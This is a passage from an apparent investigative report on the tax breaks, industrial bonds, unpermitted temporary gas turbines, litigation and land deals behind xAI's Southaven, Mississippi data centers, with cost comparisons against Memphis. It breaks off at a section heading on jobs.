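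That reassessment also lowered xAI's future bill. The state had required DeSoto County to bring its valuations closer to market prices, and average valuations rose from 56% to 85% of market value. The county, schools, college and city then cut their tax rates, largely to spare residents a big increase. Before the cuts, the combined rate in Southaven was 144.36 mills. At that rate, the normal tax on $1 billion of new equipment would have been $21.65 million, or $7.22 million under a one-third fee. Homeowners got the lower rate along with a higher valuation, but newly bought equipment had no outdated valuation to correct, so its owner benefits from the full rate cut. Local officials adopted the new rates months before Musk said xAI had bought the Southaven building, and there is no sign that they had the company in mind.

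### What is known about the Southaven agreement

The MDA's December 2025 minutes do not include the agreement's percentage, length or start date, or any forecast of payments. AP reported only that the county and city had agreed to "substantially reduced property taxes".

| Term | What the law requires | What is public about MZX Tech's agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the fee | at least one-third of the normal tax | not disclosed |
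| Form of the fee | a fraction or a dollar amount | not disclosed |
| Length | up to 30 years, and up to ten for each item | not disclosed |
| Start date | set by the agreement | not disclosed |
| Property covered | any or all of the site, except road vehicles | not disclosed |
| Expected payments | no forecast required | none published |

One-third is therefore the lowest fee the law allows, and the percentage the county and city negotiated is not known. It could be 40% or 50%. At 50%, the first-year fee on $1 billion of new equipment would be $9.1 million instead of $6.1 million, so the calculations above that use one-third give the minimum payment. The 30-year term is also a maximum. If the agreement lasts only ten years, xAI's later generations of servers would get little or no discount.

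These local property tax agreements begin once a company has invested at least $60 million and its data center is operating, according to Lin. If the first phase in Southaven opened in February 2026, as CNR reported, xAI may have met both conditions within weeks of the announcement. The first payment could come later, since Amazon will start paying Madison County in 2027 for buildings it has already completed.

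There may be more than one agreement. The Mississippi governor's office wrote in January that the city and county were supporting xAI's "projects through fee-in-lieu agreements", using the plural for both. The Mississippi Development Authority's agenda for 24 February 2026 listed another fee-in-lieu agreement between the same county, city and company, again for final approval. The agenda has no description of the property or reference to the December agreement.

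The February item could replace the first agreement, but it seems more likely to be a separate contract. Two other grants on the same agenda are labeled "amended and restated", the usual wording for a revised contract, and the MZX Tech item is not. By then MZX Tech owned the power plant site as well as the warehouse, so each site might have its own agreement. If so, the public doesn't know the terms of either agreement.

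The assessor's valuation affects xAI's tax bill as much as the percentage does. At the one-third floor, every $100 million cut from the appraised value would save xAI about $606,000 a year. Amazon has already appealed a data center valuation in Mississippi. In August 2026, Madison County's supervisors rejected that appeal and accepted the county assessor's valuation of five Amazon buildings, which preserved millions of dollars in tax revenue, according to *Madison County Rejects Amazon's Valuation Appeal for Canton Data Centers* (Ireland, 2026). DeSoto County's assessor could face a similar dispute over a warehouse full of AI chips, for which few comparable sales exist.

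### What xAI pays in Memphis

xAI pays property tax without an abatement in Memphis, a few minutes' drive north. Its data center there was not receiving tax breaks, unlike other projects in the city, according to The Center Square's *Memphis leaders excited about revenue from xAI but lawsuit looms*.

In *Here's what xAI will pay in property taxes*, Hardiman of The Daily Memphian found that xAI's expected property tax in Memphis was far less than its reported investment could have produced. xAI and the Greater Memphis Chamber put the company's investment in its first site, a former Electrolux factory, at $12 billion, while the city and county together expected a little over $30 million in tax. Hardiman described the difference as a tax break for a company that had not formally received one.

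The first year's payments were lower again. xAI paid Shelby County, which includes Memphis, $12,512,756.12 in February 2026 for its 2025 taxes, according to The Daily Memphian's *Tax revenue from xAI projected to double*. The city probably received about $13 million, since a quarter of its receipts came to $3.259 million. Together that makes about $25.5 million, close to the $26 million that the City of Memphis had projected for the first year, with $12 million for the city and $14 million for the county.

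The second data center increased xAI's property tax bill. In March 2026, Hardiman (2026) reported that the two sites had been newly appraised at $3.5 billion. The county projected that xAI could pay it almost $28 million. In April, the Tri-State Defender reported that Mayor Paul Young put the company's city property taxes at roughly $26 million. Together that is about $54 million a year, or 1.5% of the appraised value.

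The same appraised value in Southaven would produce a very different bill:

| Property appraised at $3.5 billion | Yearly payment | Share of appraised value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memphis, from city and county estimates | about $54 million | 1.5% |
| Southaven, normal tax | $63.6 million | 1.8% |
| Southaven, one-third fee | $21.2 million | 0.6% |

Southaven's normal tax would be somewhat higher than Memphis's, but if the Southaven fee were set at the legal minimum, xAI would pay well under half of what it pays in Memphis. This comparison is rough because Tennessee and Mississippi may appraise the same chips differently, and the Southaven fee could be above the minimum. The fee would have to be about 85% of Southaven's normal tax to equal the Memphis payment.

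The Memphis appraisal also suggests that the Southaven project's taxable value could be far below $20 billion. The $3.5 billion appraisal covers two data centers, yet it is only 29% of the $12 billion that xAI reportedly invested in the first one. Some of that money may not have been spent by the valuation date, and chips that were already running had lost part of their value. If the DeSoto County assessor applied the same ratio, a $20 billion investment would be appraised at about $5.8 billion. The one-third fee would then be about $35 million a year, compared with $121 million if the property were appraised at full cost.

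Shelby County's methods may change. In October 2026 the new county assessor, Javier Bailey, said he and other assessors were working on legislation to tax data centers differently, according to The Daily Memphian's *Assessor says SpaceXAI, data centers need new tax code*.

### How Memphis spends the money

In August 2025 the Memphis City Council voted 11–0 to direct part of xAI's property tax to nearby communities, as Dries (2025) reported in *City Council votes on xAI tax revenue, MATA money, Oak Court OK*. The Community Benefit Ordinance directs 25% of what the city receives from xAI to neighborhoods within five miles of the data center. The other 75% goes into the city's budget, as other property tax does. According to The Daily Memphian's *Why is Memphis $16.6 million ahead?*, revenue from the company was helping keep Memphis $16.6 million ahead of its budget in November 2026.

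The city said the neighborhood money could total more than $100 million over a decade as xAI expands. The Tri-State Defender instead described $100 million as the total for the city, with a quarter going to the neighborhoods. A quarter of $26 million is $6.5 million a year, or $65 million over ten years, so xAI's city taxes would have to average more than $40 million a year to reach the city's figure. Because chips lose value, the company would have to keep buying new ones for Memphis.

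The first year's share was about $3.26 million. In July 2026, Young presented a spending plan that included home repairs, a paid cleanup program and environmental testing in the 38109 zip code, the Memphis Flyer reported. Many residents objected, and a town hall in September ended abruptly after people there rejected the plan and asked for investment in health care, according to The Daily Memphian's *Southwest Memphis residents balk at city officials' $3.2 million SpaceXAI tax fund*. By November the city was going ahead with home repairs and had set aside the first $2 million for grants of up to $25,000 to low-income residents, as Haslam (2026) reported in *$3.26 million in SpaceX AI data center revenue will be pumped back*. If every household receives the maximum, that will cover 80 homes.

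The Mississippi governor's office said that xAI's taxes would support schools, police, firefighters, parks and other services in Southaven, but gave no amounts. Section 27-31-104 protects the schools' share of the fee but doesn't reserve any of it for the neighborhoods closest to a project. It doesn't appear to stop Southaven from setting aside part of its own share for them, as Memphis has done. On property appraised at $3.5 billion, the city would receive about $7.1 million a year at the one-third floor, a quarter of which would be about $1.8 million.

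## The power plant: bonds, turbines and permits

xAI makes its own electricity in Southaven. It burns natural gas in turbines on Stanton Road, on the old power plant site it bought in July 2025, and sends the power to its data centers nearby. The state helped with both the financing and the permits. The MDA approved bonds that can lower the tax on building the plant, and the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ), which regulates air pollution, let xAI run dozens of turbines without an air permit.

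According to the NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), sent to xAI in February, the company first brought in the turbines to supply Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, and had not disclosed how it would power the new Southaven warehouse. Route Fifty's June report, *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026), describes the turbines as powering data centers in both cities. The buildings are close together and SpaceX counts the warehouse as part of Colossus 2, so the data centers most likely share the plant, but xAI does not appear to have published how much power each one gets.

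The plant is in Southaven, which matters to the deal because the city gets the exhaust while Memphis and Shelby County collect the property tax on Colossus 2. Southaven can tax the plant, though the fee may be reduced.

### Bonds that xAI buys from itself

The Mississippi Development Authority's 14 October 2025 agenda included a proposal for up to $600 million of industrial revenue bonds to build and equip MZX Tech's power plant. The Mississippi Business Finance Corporation, a public body, would issue the bonds and sell them to X.AI, LLC, so the borrower and the lender would both be xAI companies.

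The Mississippi Development Authority approved the proposal at that meeting, according to its minutes. As in December, the dates on the minutes are unreliable. The heading is dated 12 November, and Cork's certification is dated 27 August, seven weeks before the meeting. But the text gives the meeting date as 14 October, and the items match the agenda.

The approval allowed the corporation to issue up to $600 million in bonds, but neither xAI nor the state appears to have announced a sale. The corporation may have issued all, some or none of them.

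With $100 million as an example, the arrangement works like this:

1. The corporation issues a $100 million bond, and X.AI pays for it.
2. The corporation lends the $100 million to MZX Tech.
3. MZX Tech spends the money on turbines and other equipment.
4. MZX Tech repays the loan with interest, and the corporation passes the payments on to X.AI.

No outside investor puts in any money, and xAI ends up owing the debt to itself. The purpose is to save on sales and use tax, which Mississippi generally doesn't charge on materials and equipment that a company buys with the proceeds of these bonds. If xAI gave MZX Tech $100 million in cash to buy turbines, MZX Tech could owe $7 million in tax at the general rate. If the same cash passes through the corporation first, MZX Tech owes no tax on the purchase.

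For the full amount, the saving at the general rate is:

$600 million × 0.07 = $42 million

That figure is an upper limit, because some of the money would probably go to labor and other costs that the state doesn't tax at 7%. If the turbines qualified for the 1.5% rate on manufacturing machinery, the saving would fall to $9 million.

Companies can also seek a local property tax exemption on property they finance this way, although MZX Tech already had property tax relief through the fee-in-lieu program. A federal tax advantage is unlikely. Investors pay no federal income tax on the interest from certain public bonds, but most such bonds for private projects count toward their state's yearly limit. The October agenda lists allocations from Mississippi's limit for a waste company and an apartment project, but none for MZX Tech.

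The corporation owes the bondholder only what MZX Tech pays on its loan, so taxpayers do not repay the bonds. If MZX Tech stopped paying, X.AI would lose its own money. The cost to the public is the sales tax the state doesn't collect.

xAI probably needed the bonds because it could not rely on the data center exemption for the plant. In October 2025 the MDA had not yet approved MZX Tech's performance agreement, and the data center that the turbines were serving was in Tennessee, where Mississippi cannot certify anything. The bonds gave xAI a separate way to avoid the tax.

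Other companies use the same arrangement. At the October meeting, the Mississippi Development Authority (MDA) also approved up to $60 million of bonds for the solar company MS Solar 5, with MS Solar 5 Affiliate as the buyer. Another MDA agenda lists the same kind of proposal for Howard Industries, for up to $260 million. xAI's request was unusual mainly for its size, and even $600 million may cover only part of the plant. xAI told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality in 2025 that it planned about 1.2 gigawatts of permanent capacity. The bonds come to $500 per kilowatt of that capacity, which would be cheap for a new gas plant.

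### Turbines on trailers

The bonds could make the plant cheaper, but xAI also needed electricity before it could get a permit and build the plant. On 25 July 2025, it told MDEQ by email that it would use portable gas turbines in the meantime. The company accepted that its permanent turbines needed a permit before construction, but argued that the rules allowed temporary turbines without one.

Jaricus Whitlock, who heads MDEQ's air division, agreed in a letter four days later. He reasoned that each turbine would be "mobile", because it would stay on a trailer, and "temporary", because xAI intended to keep it on the site for less than 12 months. He also urged the company to limit emissions of fine particles and of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, because DeSoto County already had poor air quality. The first three turbines arrived on 1 August, three days after his letter.

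This arguably helped xAI's schedule more than anything else the state did, and it cost the treasury nothing. A permit for the permanent turbines was more than seven months away, and some of those turbines were still behind schedule a year later.

xAI had not told MDEQ how many turbines it would bring, what models they were or how much power they would produce, and Whitlock's letter did not stop the number from growing. According to the emails that the NAACP obtained through public records requests, the company's consultant first described a plan for 16 turbines. Within a month it was 18, and in December it was 27. When the count reached 46 in May 2026, MDEQ said that xAI didn't have to notify it about additions, as reported in Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*. Asked whether there was any limit, the agency said it was "evaluating the situation".

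By 15 July there were 69 turbines with a combined rating of about 1,776 megawatts, nearly one and a half times the capacity xAI had planned for its permanent plant.

Fourteen of the 69 turbines are smaller models with selective catalytic reduction, which removes most of the nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. The other 55 inject purified water to cool the flame, which is less effective. xAI's consultant gave MDEQ a figure of 25 parts per million of nitrogen oxides for one of the larger models. The company used 2 parts per million in its permit application for turbines with the catalytic system.

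### The permit for 41 permanent turbines

While the temporary turbines ran, MDEQ processed xAI's application for the permanent plant. The company needed a Prevention of Significant Deterioration permit, which federal law requires for major new sources of air pollution in areas that meet national air standards. It applied in July 2025. MDEQ published a draft permit on 16 January 2026 and held a hearing in Southaven on 17 February.

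On 10 March the Mississippi Environmental Quality Permit Board voted unanimously to let xAI install 41 turbines, according to Mississippi Public Broadcasting's *Mississippi regulators approve permit for xAI gas turbines in Southaven*. The turbines would have a total capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, an average of about 29 megawatts each. Whitlock said computer modeling showed that the emissions would stay within federal and state standards. Regulators have to approve a project that meets those standards, even when residents object.

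The process took about seven months, and the Clean Air Act gives regulators up to a year once an application is complete. The NAACP (2026) objected that the board voted only three weeks after the public comment period closed, and said that internal documents showed MDEQ was under great pressure to move quickly. Wittenberg (2026), in *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*, reported that an xAI official had discussed the project at the White House a week before the vote. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show that more time would have changed the board's decision.

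The NAACP also argued that the permit underestimated the plant's pollution and ignored the turbines already running there. It cited a study estimating that the permanent turbines would cause $30 million to $44 million a year in health damage across the Memphis area. If that estimate is right, the damage would exceed the roughly $21 million a year that local governments would collect from a one-third fee on property appraised at $3.5 billion. Many of the people who breathe the exhaust live in Tennessee and get nothing from the fee.

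The Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law group, appealed the permit on behalf of the NAACP and two local organizations. The appeal went first to the board that had granted the permit, which upheld its decision after a hearing on 9 and 10 November 2026 (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*).

### The order to retire the temporary turbines

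The permit covered only the 41 permanent turbines, and the 12-month limit on the earliest temporary ones was about to expire when the state acted. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), dated 30 July, sets a retirement date for each of the 69 turbines and bars xAI from bringing more to Stanton Road. The order is a settlement, and xAI proposed the retirement schedule.

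| Temporary turbines | Arrived | Rated capacity | Must stop by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 larger turbines | August 2025 | 290 MW | 18–28 August 2026 |
| 2 larger turbines | December 2025 | 55 MW | 17 December 2026 |
| 14 smaller turbines with catalytic controls | August 2025 – January 2026 | 231 MW | 31 December 2026 |
| 42 larger turbines | March – July 2026 | 1,200 MW | March – July 2027 |
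| Total: 69 | | 1,776 MW | 14 July 2027 |

All 42 turbines in the biggest group arrived after the permit board's vote in March, and 32 of them came after the NAACP sued xAI in April. The order keeps the original 12-month limit for most of the turbines but lets 13 of the 14 smaller ones run longer, three of them for 17 months. xAI had asked for the extra time because supply problems had delayed some of its permanent turbines. MDEQ justified the extension by saying that the smaller turbines have cleaner exhaust and could meet the limits in the permanent permit.

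xAI must report retirements every two weeks, keep its existing pollution controls running, and test the emissions of the 14 smaller turbines. The order does not require tests of the other 55, which have the weaker controls. A turbine that breaks the conditions loses its "mobile" status and becomes subject to the normal permit rules. The order sets no fine for this, although MDEQ keeps its power to take enforcement action.

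In return, MDEQ agreed that xAI had not violated Mississippi's air permit rules by running the turbines, and would not violate the rules by continuing to run them on schedule. This agreement is valuable to xAI because it faces a lawsuit over the same turbines.

xAI said it had met the first deadline. It announced on X that it had shut down 11 turbines, according to Bennett (2026), in *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*, which matches the number due to stop in August. The schedule allows the other 58 to remain in early December 2026, but 16 of them must stop by the end of the year.

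The final deadline, when the last temporary turbine must stop in July 2027, may be harder to meet. Even if all 41 permanent turbines are ready by then, they would provide about a third less capacity than the 69 temporary turbines did at their peak. xAI would then have to use less power, connect to the grid or get a permit for more turbines, while it plans more data centers in Southaven. MDEQ has already relaxed the 12-month limit once because permanent turbines were late.

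### The possible $6.1 million penalty

xAI told investors on 22 October 2026 that it might have to pay Mississippi as much as $6.1 million in environmental penalties. These concern rainwater running off construction sites and have nothing to do with the turbines, as explained in Mississippi Today's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* (2026).

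State law requires a permit before large construction work begins, so that rain doesn't wash soil and chemicals into streams. MZX Tech applied for permits in 2026, but at a meeting with the company in July, MDEQ learned that work had already started on about 30 acres. Inspectors visited the next day and found that the company had not protected the storm drains at the Stateline Road warehouse or at a former training facility next to Horn Lake Creek. They also noted that the warehouse property's last construction permit had expired in 2023.

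MDEQ sent two notices of violation on 10 August and said both would be subject to the maximum penalty of $25,000 a day. At that rate, xAI's figure of $6.1 million equals 244 days of violations, or 122 days at each of the two sites. xAI has not explained how it reached that figure, and MDEQ declined to confirm it. As of early November, xAI and MDEQ were still negotiating a single settlement.

The sum is small for a project of this size. xAI saves $6.1 million in state sales tax on about $87 million of equipment, so a fine this large would give the company little reason to delay construction while it waits for a permit.

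### The lawsuit over the turbines

The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech in federal court in April 2026. It wants the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, order better pollution controls and impose penalties. The Southern Environmental Law Center and Earthjustice, another nonprofit environmental law group, represent the NAACP. When they sued, they counted 27 turbines that could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*.

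The central question is whether a turbine on a trailer needs the same permit as one on a concrete foundation. MDEQ relied on an exemption for mobile engines. The NAACP's lawyers replied that each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Earthjustice says the federal Environmental Protection Agency had also ruled that such turbines need permits before they run.

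xAI's main defense is that it followed the state's instructions. It also argued that the NAACP had no standing to sue and was trying to interfere with decisions that Congress had left to regulators, as summarized in MLex's *XAI files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026).

In June the US Justice Department asked to join the private lawsuit against xAI and have it dismissed, arguing that the AI data center needed the plant's power. Governor Reeves supported the request, extending the state's help for the company beyond taxes and permits. In a letter that Route Fifty quoted, he urged intervention to protect "vital state and national interests".

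Judge Debra Brown's court refused the Justice Department's request on 19 October. On 30 October, Brown denied xAI's motion to dismiss (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She found that the plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi's air plan adopts. She wrote that MDEQ had given xAI fair notice of its view, but that MDEQ's view did not bind the court. She also rejected xAI's argument that the Constitution bars private groups from bringing such suits.

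The ruling is a serious setback for xAI because it rejects the legal basis of the July 2025 letter. It does not end the case or order xAI to switch off any turbines. The NAACP had asked for such an order in a May brief (Earthjustice, 2026).

MDEQ told Mississippi Today that it was not a party to the case and that the ruling did not bind it. The agency said it would make sure its policies complied with the law once the litigation was over. xAI can therefore keep running turbines under the state's schedule until a court orders otherwise, even though a federal judge has found that the exemption doesn't apply to them.

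The potential penalties are much larger than those for the construction sites. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation. For a single violation lasting one year, the maximum would be:

$124,426 × 365 = about $45.4 million

The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations and how much of the maximum it imposes. xAI's reliance on MDEQ may lower the amount, because the Clean Air Act requires judges to consider a company's good faith when they set a penalty.

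Residents have brought a separate proposed class action over noise from the plant. xAI and SpaceX have asked the court to dismiss several of the residents' claims, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

### Who pays for the power

xAI pays to build and run the Stanton Road plant, and there is no sign that a utility is recovering the cost from other customers. This is a real advantage of the arrangement. In neighboring Louisiana, officials of the utility Entergy have backed away from promises that customers would not pay for the power infrastructure of a huge data center project there, as Harress reported.

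Fuel is probably one of the plant's biggest running costs. A rough estimate is possible with typical figures for this kind of plant, assuming that each megawatt-hour takes 9.5 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas and that gas costs $4 per million Btu. At full output all year:

- electricity: 1,200 megawatts × 8,760 hours = about 10.5 million megawatt-hours
- gas: 10.5 million × 9.5 = about 100 million units of a million Btu each
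- cost: 100 million × $4 = about $400 million

If the state normally taxed that gas at 7%, an exemption would save xAI about $28 million a year. Over two years, that would exceed the entire sales tax saving on the bonds. It is unclear whether the state's utility exemption for data centers covers fuel used to generate power that goes to Tennessee.

Neither xAI nor the state appears to have published contracts for the gas supply or any grid connection in Southaven, or said who paid for any new pipeline or grid connection. According to the NAACP, the Memphis utility said in May 2025 that it had discussed up to 1.1 gigawatts of grid power with xAI for Colossus 2 but had no final request. If xAI turns to the grid when it retires its temporary turbines, the effect on other customers will depend on how much of the new equipment the company pays for.

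xAI has binding obligations on air pollution. The permit for the 41 permanent turbines limits their emissions, and the July 2026 order requires the company to keep the existing controls on the temporary ones. On electricity bills and water, no binding commitment by xAI or the state appears to be public. The stormwater permits deal with runoff from construction and don't limit how much water the company uses, and the July order doesn't limit it either, although 55 of the temporary turbines need purified water to control their emissions. The performance agreement with the MDA could contain promises on these points, but its terms are not public.

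## The land swap and later expansion

The January announcement covered one data center in a converted warehouse. By November 2026, xAI was preparing two more in Southaven, one on land the city had owned.

### What the city and xAI exchanged

Southaven's police officers and firefighters trained on 51 acres of city land at 8425 Tulane Road, across from xAI's power plant. The city traded this land to MZX Tech for 69 acres on Swinnea Road and $40 million to build new city facilities, according to city documents cited in *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap* (Strebig, 2026). The 69 acres surround a 20-acre parcel the city already had, as DeSoto County News reported in *Southaven to relocate police, fire training center in land-swap deal*, so Southaven ends up with about 89 acres in one place.

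Mayor Musselwhite said the old center worked but was "not ideal" and that a more central site would improve training. He presented the deal as a private investment in public safety. xAI used similar language in August, when it said it was investing $40 million in local emergency response, according to The Daily Memphian's *SpaceXAI says its working on training center for Southaven first responders* (2026).

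The $40 million is part of the price of the land, not a gift or tax revenue. It equals about a third of Southaven's yearly budget, but the city gets it only once. The money is for construction, so the city will presumably have to pay for staff and upkeep. It is unclear whether xAI will hand over the money or build the center itself.

### Judging the price

No appraisal of either tract appears to be public. The deeds are unlikely to show real prices. SuperTalk noted the same problem with the power plant site.

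Southaven has published appraisals for a land swap before. When it moved a police precinct, it gave a developer $1.5 million for construction and property appraised at $700,000 in exchange for land and a new building appraised at $3.135 million, according to DeSoto County News' *Southaven police east precinct to move*. Residents could see from these figures that the city received $935,000 more in value than it gave.

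For the xAI swap, the nearest yardstick is an advertisement. The seller of 4.92 acres on Swinnea Road wants $325,000, or about $66,000 an acre, according to Cityfeet's *8580 Swinnea Rd*. At that price:

- land the city received: 69 × $66,000 = about $4.6 million
- land the city gave up: 51 × $66,000 = about $3.4 million

Including the cash, Southaven received about $44.6 million, or 13 times what its 51 acres would be worth as ordinary vacant land. This comparison overstates the city's gain because an asking price for a small plot is weak evidence of what a large one would sell for, and because the city also gave up a working training center that it now has to replace. The city gains a lot if an equivalent center would cost $15 million, for example, but if it would cost nearly $40 million, most of the cash only makes up for what the city lost.

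The land was probably worth far more to xAI than to other buyers because it is next to the power plant. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the cost of that cluster at $35.8 billion for 946 megawatts of computing equipment, or about $38 million per megawatt. The cash payment to Southaven would pay for roughly one more megawatt. The city may have received a very good price by local standards and still have been able to ask for more.

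### The vote on 1 September

On 1 September 2026 the mayor and aldermen approved two resolutions for the Tulane Road site. One combined two parcels, and the other approved the design of a "data storage warehouse". Whitney Choat-Cook, the city's planning director, described it as a data storage facility of roughly 660,000 square feet and said the planning commission had approved the site plans unanimously.

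Alderman Charlie Hoots cast the only vote against the design. He told Strebig that xAI had a lot under way in the city and had finished none of it. He was also worried about the temporary turbines and the extra time the state had given xAI to remove them. Hoots didn't think the land deal itself was bad for the city, and said xAI had made an offer that Southaven "couldn't really refuse".

He also wished the city had an ordinance on data centers, because without one it had no control over them. Southaven's industrial zoning allows warehouses for "data storage", which lets in data centers. The aldermen were therefore reviewing the design of a building whose use the zoning already allowed. Neighboring Olive Branch had passed significant restrictions on data centers two weeks earlier, and its planning director named Southaven's zoning language as part of the problem. In November, Horn Lake, another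 neighbor, was considering a moratorium, according to The Daily Memphian's *Horn Lake considering data center pause*.

Because the city owned this site, it could have refused to sell, or made noise limits or a cap on turbines a condition of the sale. The reported terms of the swap include no such conditions, although the full contract might. By the September vote, MZX Tech had the land and Southaven had lost that leverage.

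The former training facility that state inspectors visited in July was probably the Tulane Road site. If so, xAI may have started construction there at least a month before the aldermen voted to approve the design.

### Gun Range and Spam

In late October Musk wrote on X that two sites called Gun Range and Spam were making good progress. Gun Range is the Tulane Road site under a new name, since it stands on the former police and fire training center, according to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026), a Russian report based on the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics. Only Spam was a new location. Before Musk's post, Harress had asked xAI, eight Southaven officials and MDEQ to confirm the plans for Spam, and none of them answered.

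The Spam site is named after the canned meat. Harress describes it as a meat plant, while ServerNews describes it as a warehouse that stored the meat. ServerNews's account fits better with xAI's plan to convert a one-story warehouse there. xAI intends to use Gun Range to train AI models and Spam to run them.

| Southaven data center | Former use | AI chips planned | Status in early December 2026 |
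| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MACROHARDRR | logistics warehouse | 220,000 | first phase running |
| Gun Range | city police and fire training center | 420,000, together with Spam | due by the end of November, opening not confirmed |
| Spam | food warehouse | included above | due in December, opening not confirmed |

Musk's dates are ambitious. The end of November was only 90 days after the aldermen approved the design for Tulane Road, where xAI had to put up new buildings. Even if Gun Range has opened, it may have started with only some of its chips, as MACROHARDRR probably did in February.

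Harress expects six data centers in the wider development, on both sides of the state line. Strebig listed five in September, before Spam became public, and three of those are in Memphis. Mississippi's tax breaks can apply only to the three in Southaven.

### What happens to the $20 billion figure

The Mississippi governor's office said the $20 billion was for the one building that xAI was retrofitting. It did not mention other data centers, and the city still owned the Tulane Road land at the time. Investment in the new sites is therefore most likely in addition to the $20 billion. Neither xAI nor the state appears to have published a new total.

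Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate. The group measures computing power in units of the H100, an older Nvidia chip, and puts Colossus 2 at 1.112 million of them. That works out at about $32,000 per unit. The Blackwell chips that xAI is installing each do the work of roughly 2.5 H100s, so each would cost about $80,000, including its share of the building and other equipment. With Musk's chip counts:

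- MACROHARDRR: 220,000 × $80,000 = $17.6 billion
- Gun Range and Spam: 420,000 × $80,000 = $33.6 billion
- all three: $51.2 billion

The result for MACROHARDRR is close to the $20 billion Reeves announced in January, which suggests that figure was realistic for one building. If Musk fills the other two as planned, xAI's investment in Southaven would be about two and a half times as large. The chip counts are targets, though, and xAI could miss them or spread the purchases over several years.

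The expansion also raises the possible cost of the tax breaks. If 70% of the $33.6 billion goes to chips and other equipment, the sales tax on that equipment would be about $1.6 billion. The income tax exemption may become more valuable too, because xAI has started renting computing power to other companies, including Anthropic and Google, and some of that income could come from Southaven.

### Whether the new buildings need new tax agreements

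MZX Tech's December 2025 agreements probably don't cover Gun Range automatically. An application for the state's data center exemption must describe the site, and MZX Tech did not own the Tulane Road land when the MDA approved its performance agreement. But the exemption also covers the expansion of a certified data center, and it is unclear whether the MDA treats a new building on a separate property as an expansion of MACROHARDRR or as a separate data center.

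| | Expansion under the existing certification | Separate certification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New application | might not be necessary | necessary before xAI builds or acquires the buildings |
| Minimum investment and jobs | no separate minimum apparent | $20 million and 20 jobs for each |
| End of the sales tax exemption | about the end of 2035 | ten years from the new certification |

A separate certification would give xAI a later end date, which could be worth a lot if it is due to replace its chips around then. It would also be risky if MZX Tech had not applied in time. Work at Tulane Road had probably begun by July. The Spam warehouse already existed, so the deadline to apply for it would have been its purchase.

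The property tax on the new sites depends on how the county and city defined the project. A fee-in-lieu agreement written only for the Stateline Road property would not cover Tulane Road or Spam, but one that included later additions in the area might. The MDA's February 2026 agenda listed another agreement for MZX Tech, but that was also months before the swap became public. Neither of the city's 1 September resolutions addressed taxes, and no agreement naming either new site appears to have been made public.

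If the new sites do need their own agreements, the county supervisors and the aldermen have to approve them, and they could ask for more than the minimum fee. The amounts could be much larger than the $40 million from the swap. In Memphis, the appraised value was about 29% of the reported investment. If DeSoto County's assessor valued Gun Range and Spam on the same basis, they would be worth about $9.7 billion for tax purposes:

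- normal property tax: about $177 million a year
- one-third fee: about $59 million a year

The difference is $118 million in the first full year, nearly three times what xAI agreed to pay for the training center. The difference would shrink as the chips aged. Without an agreement that covers these buildings, xAI would owe the full amount.

### The homes near the power plant

xAI has also been buying smaller properties. It added 10 acres in July, as Hardiman (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI buys 10 acres in Southaven*, and by October it was buying homes. The first three were on Cedarcrest Drive, Brookhaven Drive and Charleston Cove, according to Royer (2026), in *3 homes, several acres in Southaven sold to SpaceXAI affiliate*. By 1 November MZX Tech had seven, and some homeowners felt "lowballed", according to The Daily Memphian's *SpaceXAI continues Southaven buying spree, but some homeowners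 feel 'lowballed' by offers*.

xAI offered buyouts to residents who agreed not to join a lawsuit against it over noise from the power plant, according to a letter cited in *xAI Moves to Buy Out Southaven Residents Who Agree Not to Sue* (Ireland, 2026). Companies often ask for such a promise when they settle a dispute. Here, the price has to cover both the house and the owner's possible claim. An owner who accepts the ordinary market value gives up the claim for nothing, and if the noise has already lowered that value, the owner also gets less for the house.

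Each sale to xAI removes a neighbor who might complain and a possible member of the proposed class action, but the plant is no quieter for those who stay. There is no public record of sale prices, so owners can learn what xAI paid next door only from their neighbors.

### Other works and who pays for them

On 2 December Musselwhite announced that xAI would build a 64-foot wall at the power plant, presumably to reduce noise. He also said that after connecting to the grid of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, the company would cut the number of turbines to 21 that week and 12 by the end of the year. The Daily Memphian reported this in *Southaven mayor says SpaceXSI will cut turbines, build 64-foot wall*, which uses another recent name for the company. The turbine cuts would be much faster than the state's order requires, but the mayor's statement does not bind xAI.

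The grid connection makes it more important to know who pays for power equipment. At Epoch AI's ratio of power to computing, 420,000 chips would need about 900 megawatts. Twelve average-sized turbines would supply about 300. Unless the permanent turbines supply the rest, Gun Range and Spam will have to rely heavily on the grid. Neither xAI nor the utility appears to have said how they divided the cost of the connection.

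xAI's main water project is in Memphis. The company planned an $80 million plant that would let it reuse about 13 million gallons of wastewater a day, according to TechRepublic's *Elon Musk Is Turning ‘Colossus’ Data Center Into a 2-Gigawatt AI Behemoth*. The Memphis City Council approved the sale of the land in 2025, after an earlier attempt had failed, as Hardiman reported in *City Council approves land sale to xAI*. It is unclear whether the plant will ever serve the buildings in Southaven.

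The reported terms of the swap cover only land and public safety facilities. They don't specify who would pay for any road repairs or larger water mains the new data centers need, or for any extra fire crews and equipment to protect three buildings containing high-voltage machinery. Unless xAI has agreed to pay, the city, the county or their utility customers would bear those costs.

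## Jobs: promised, required and reported

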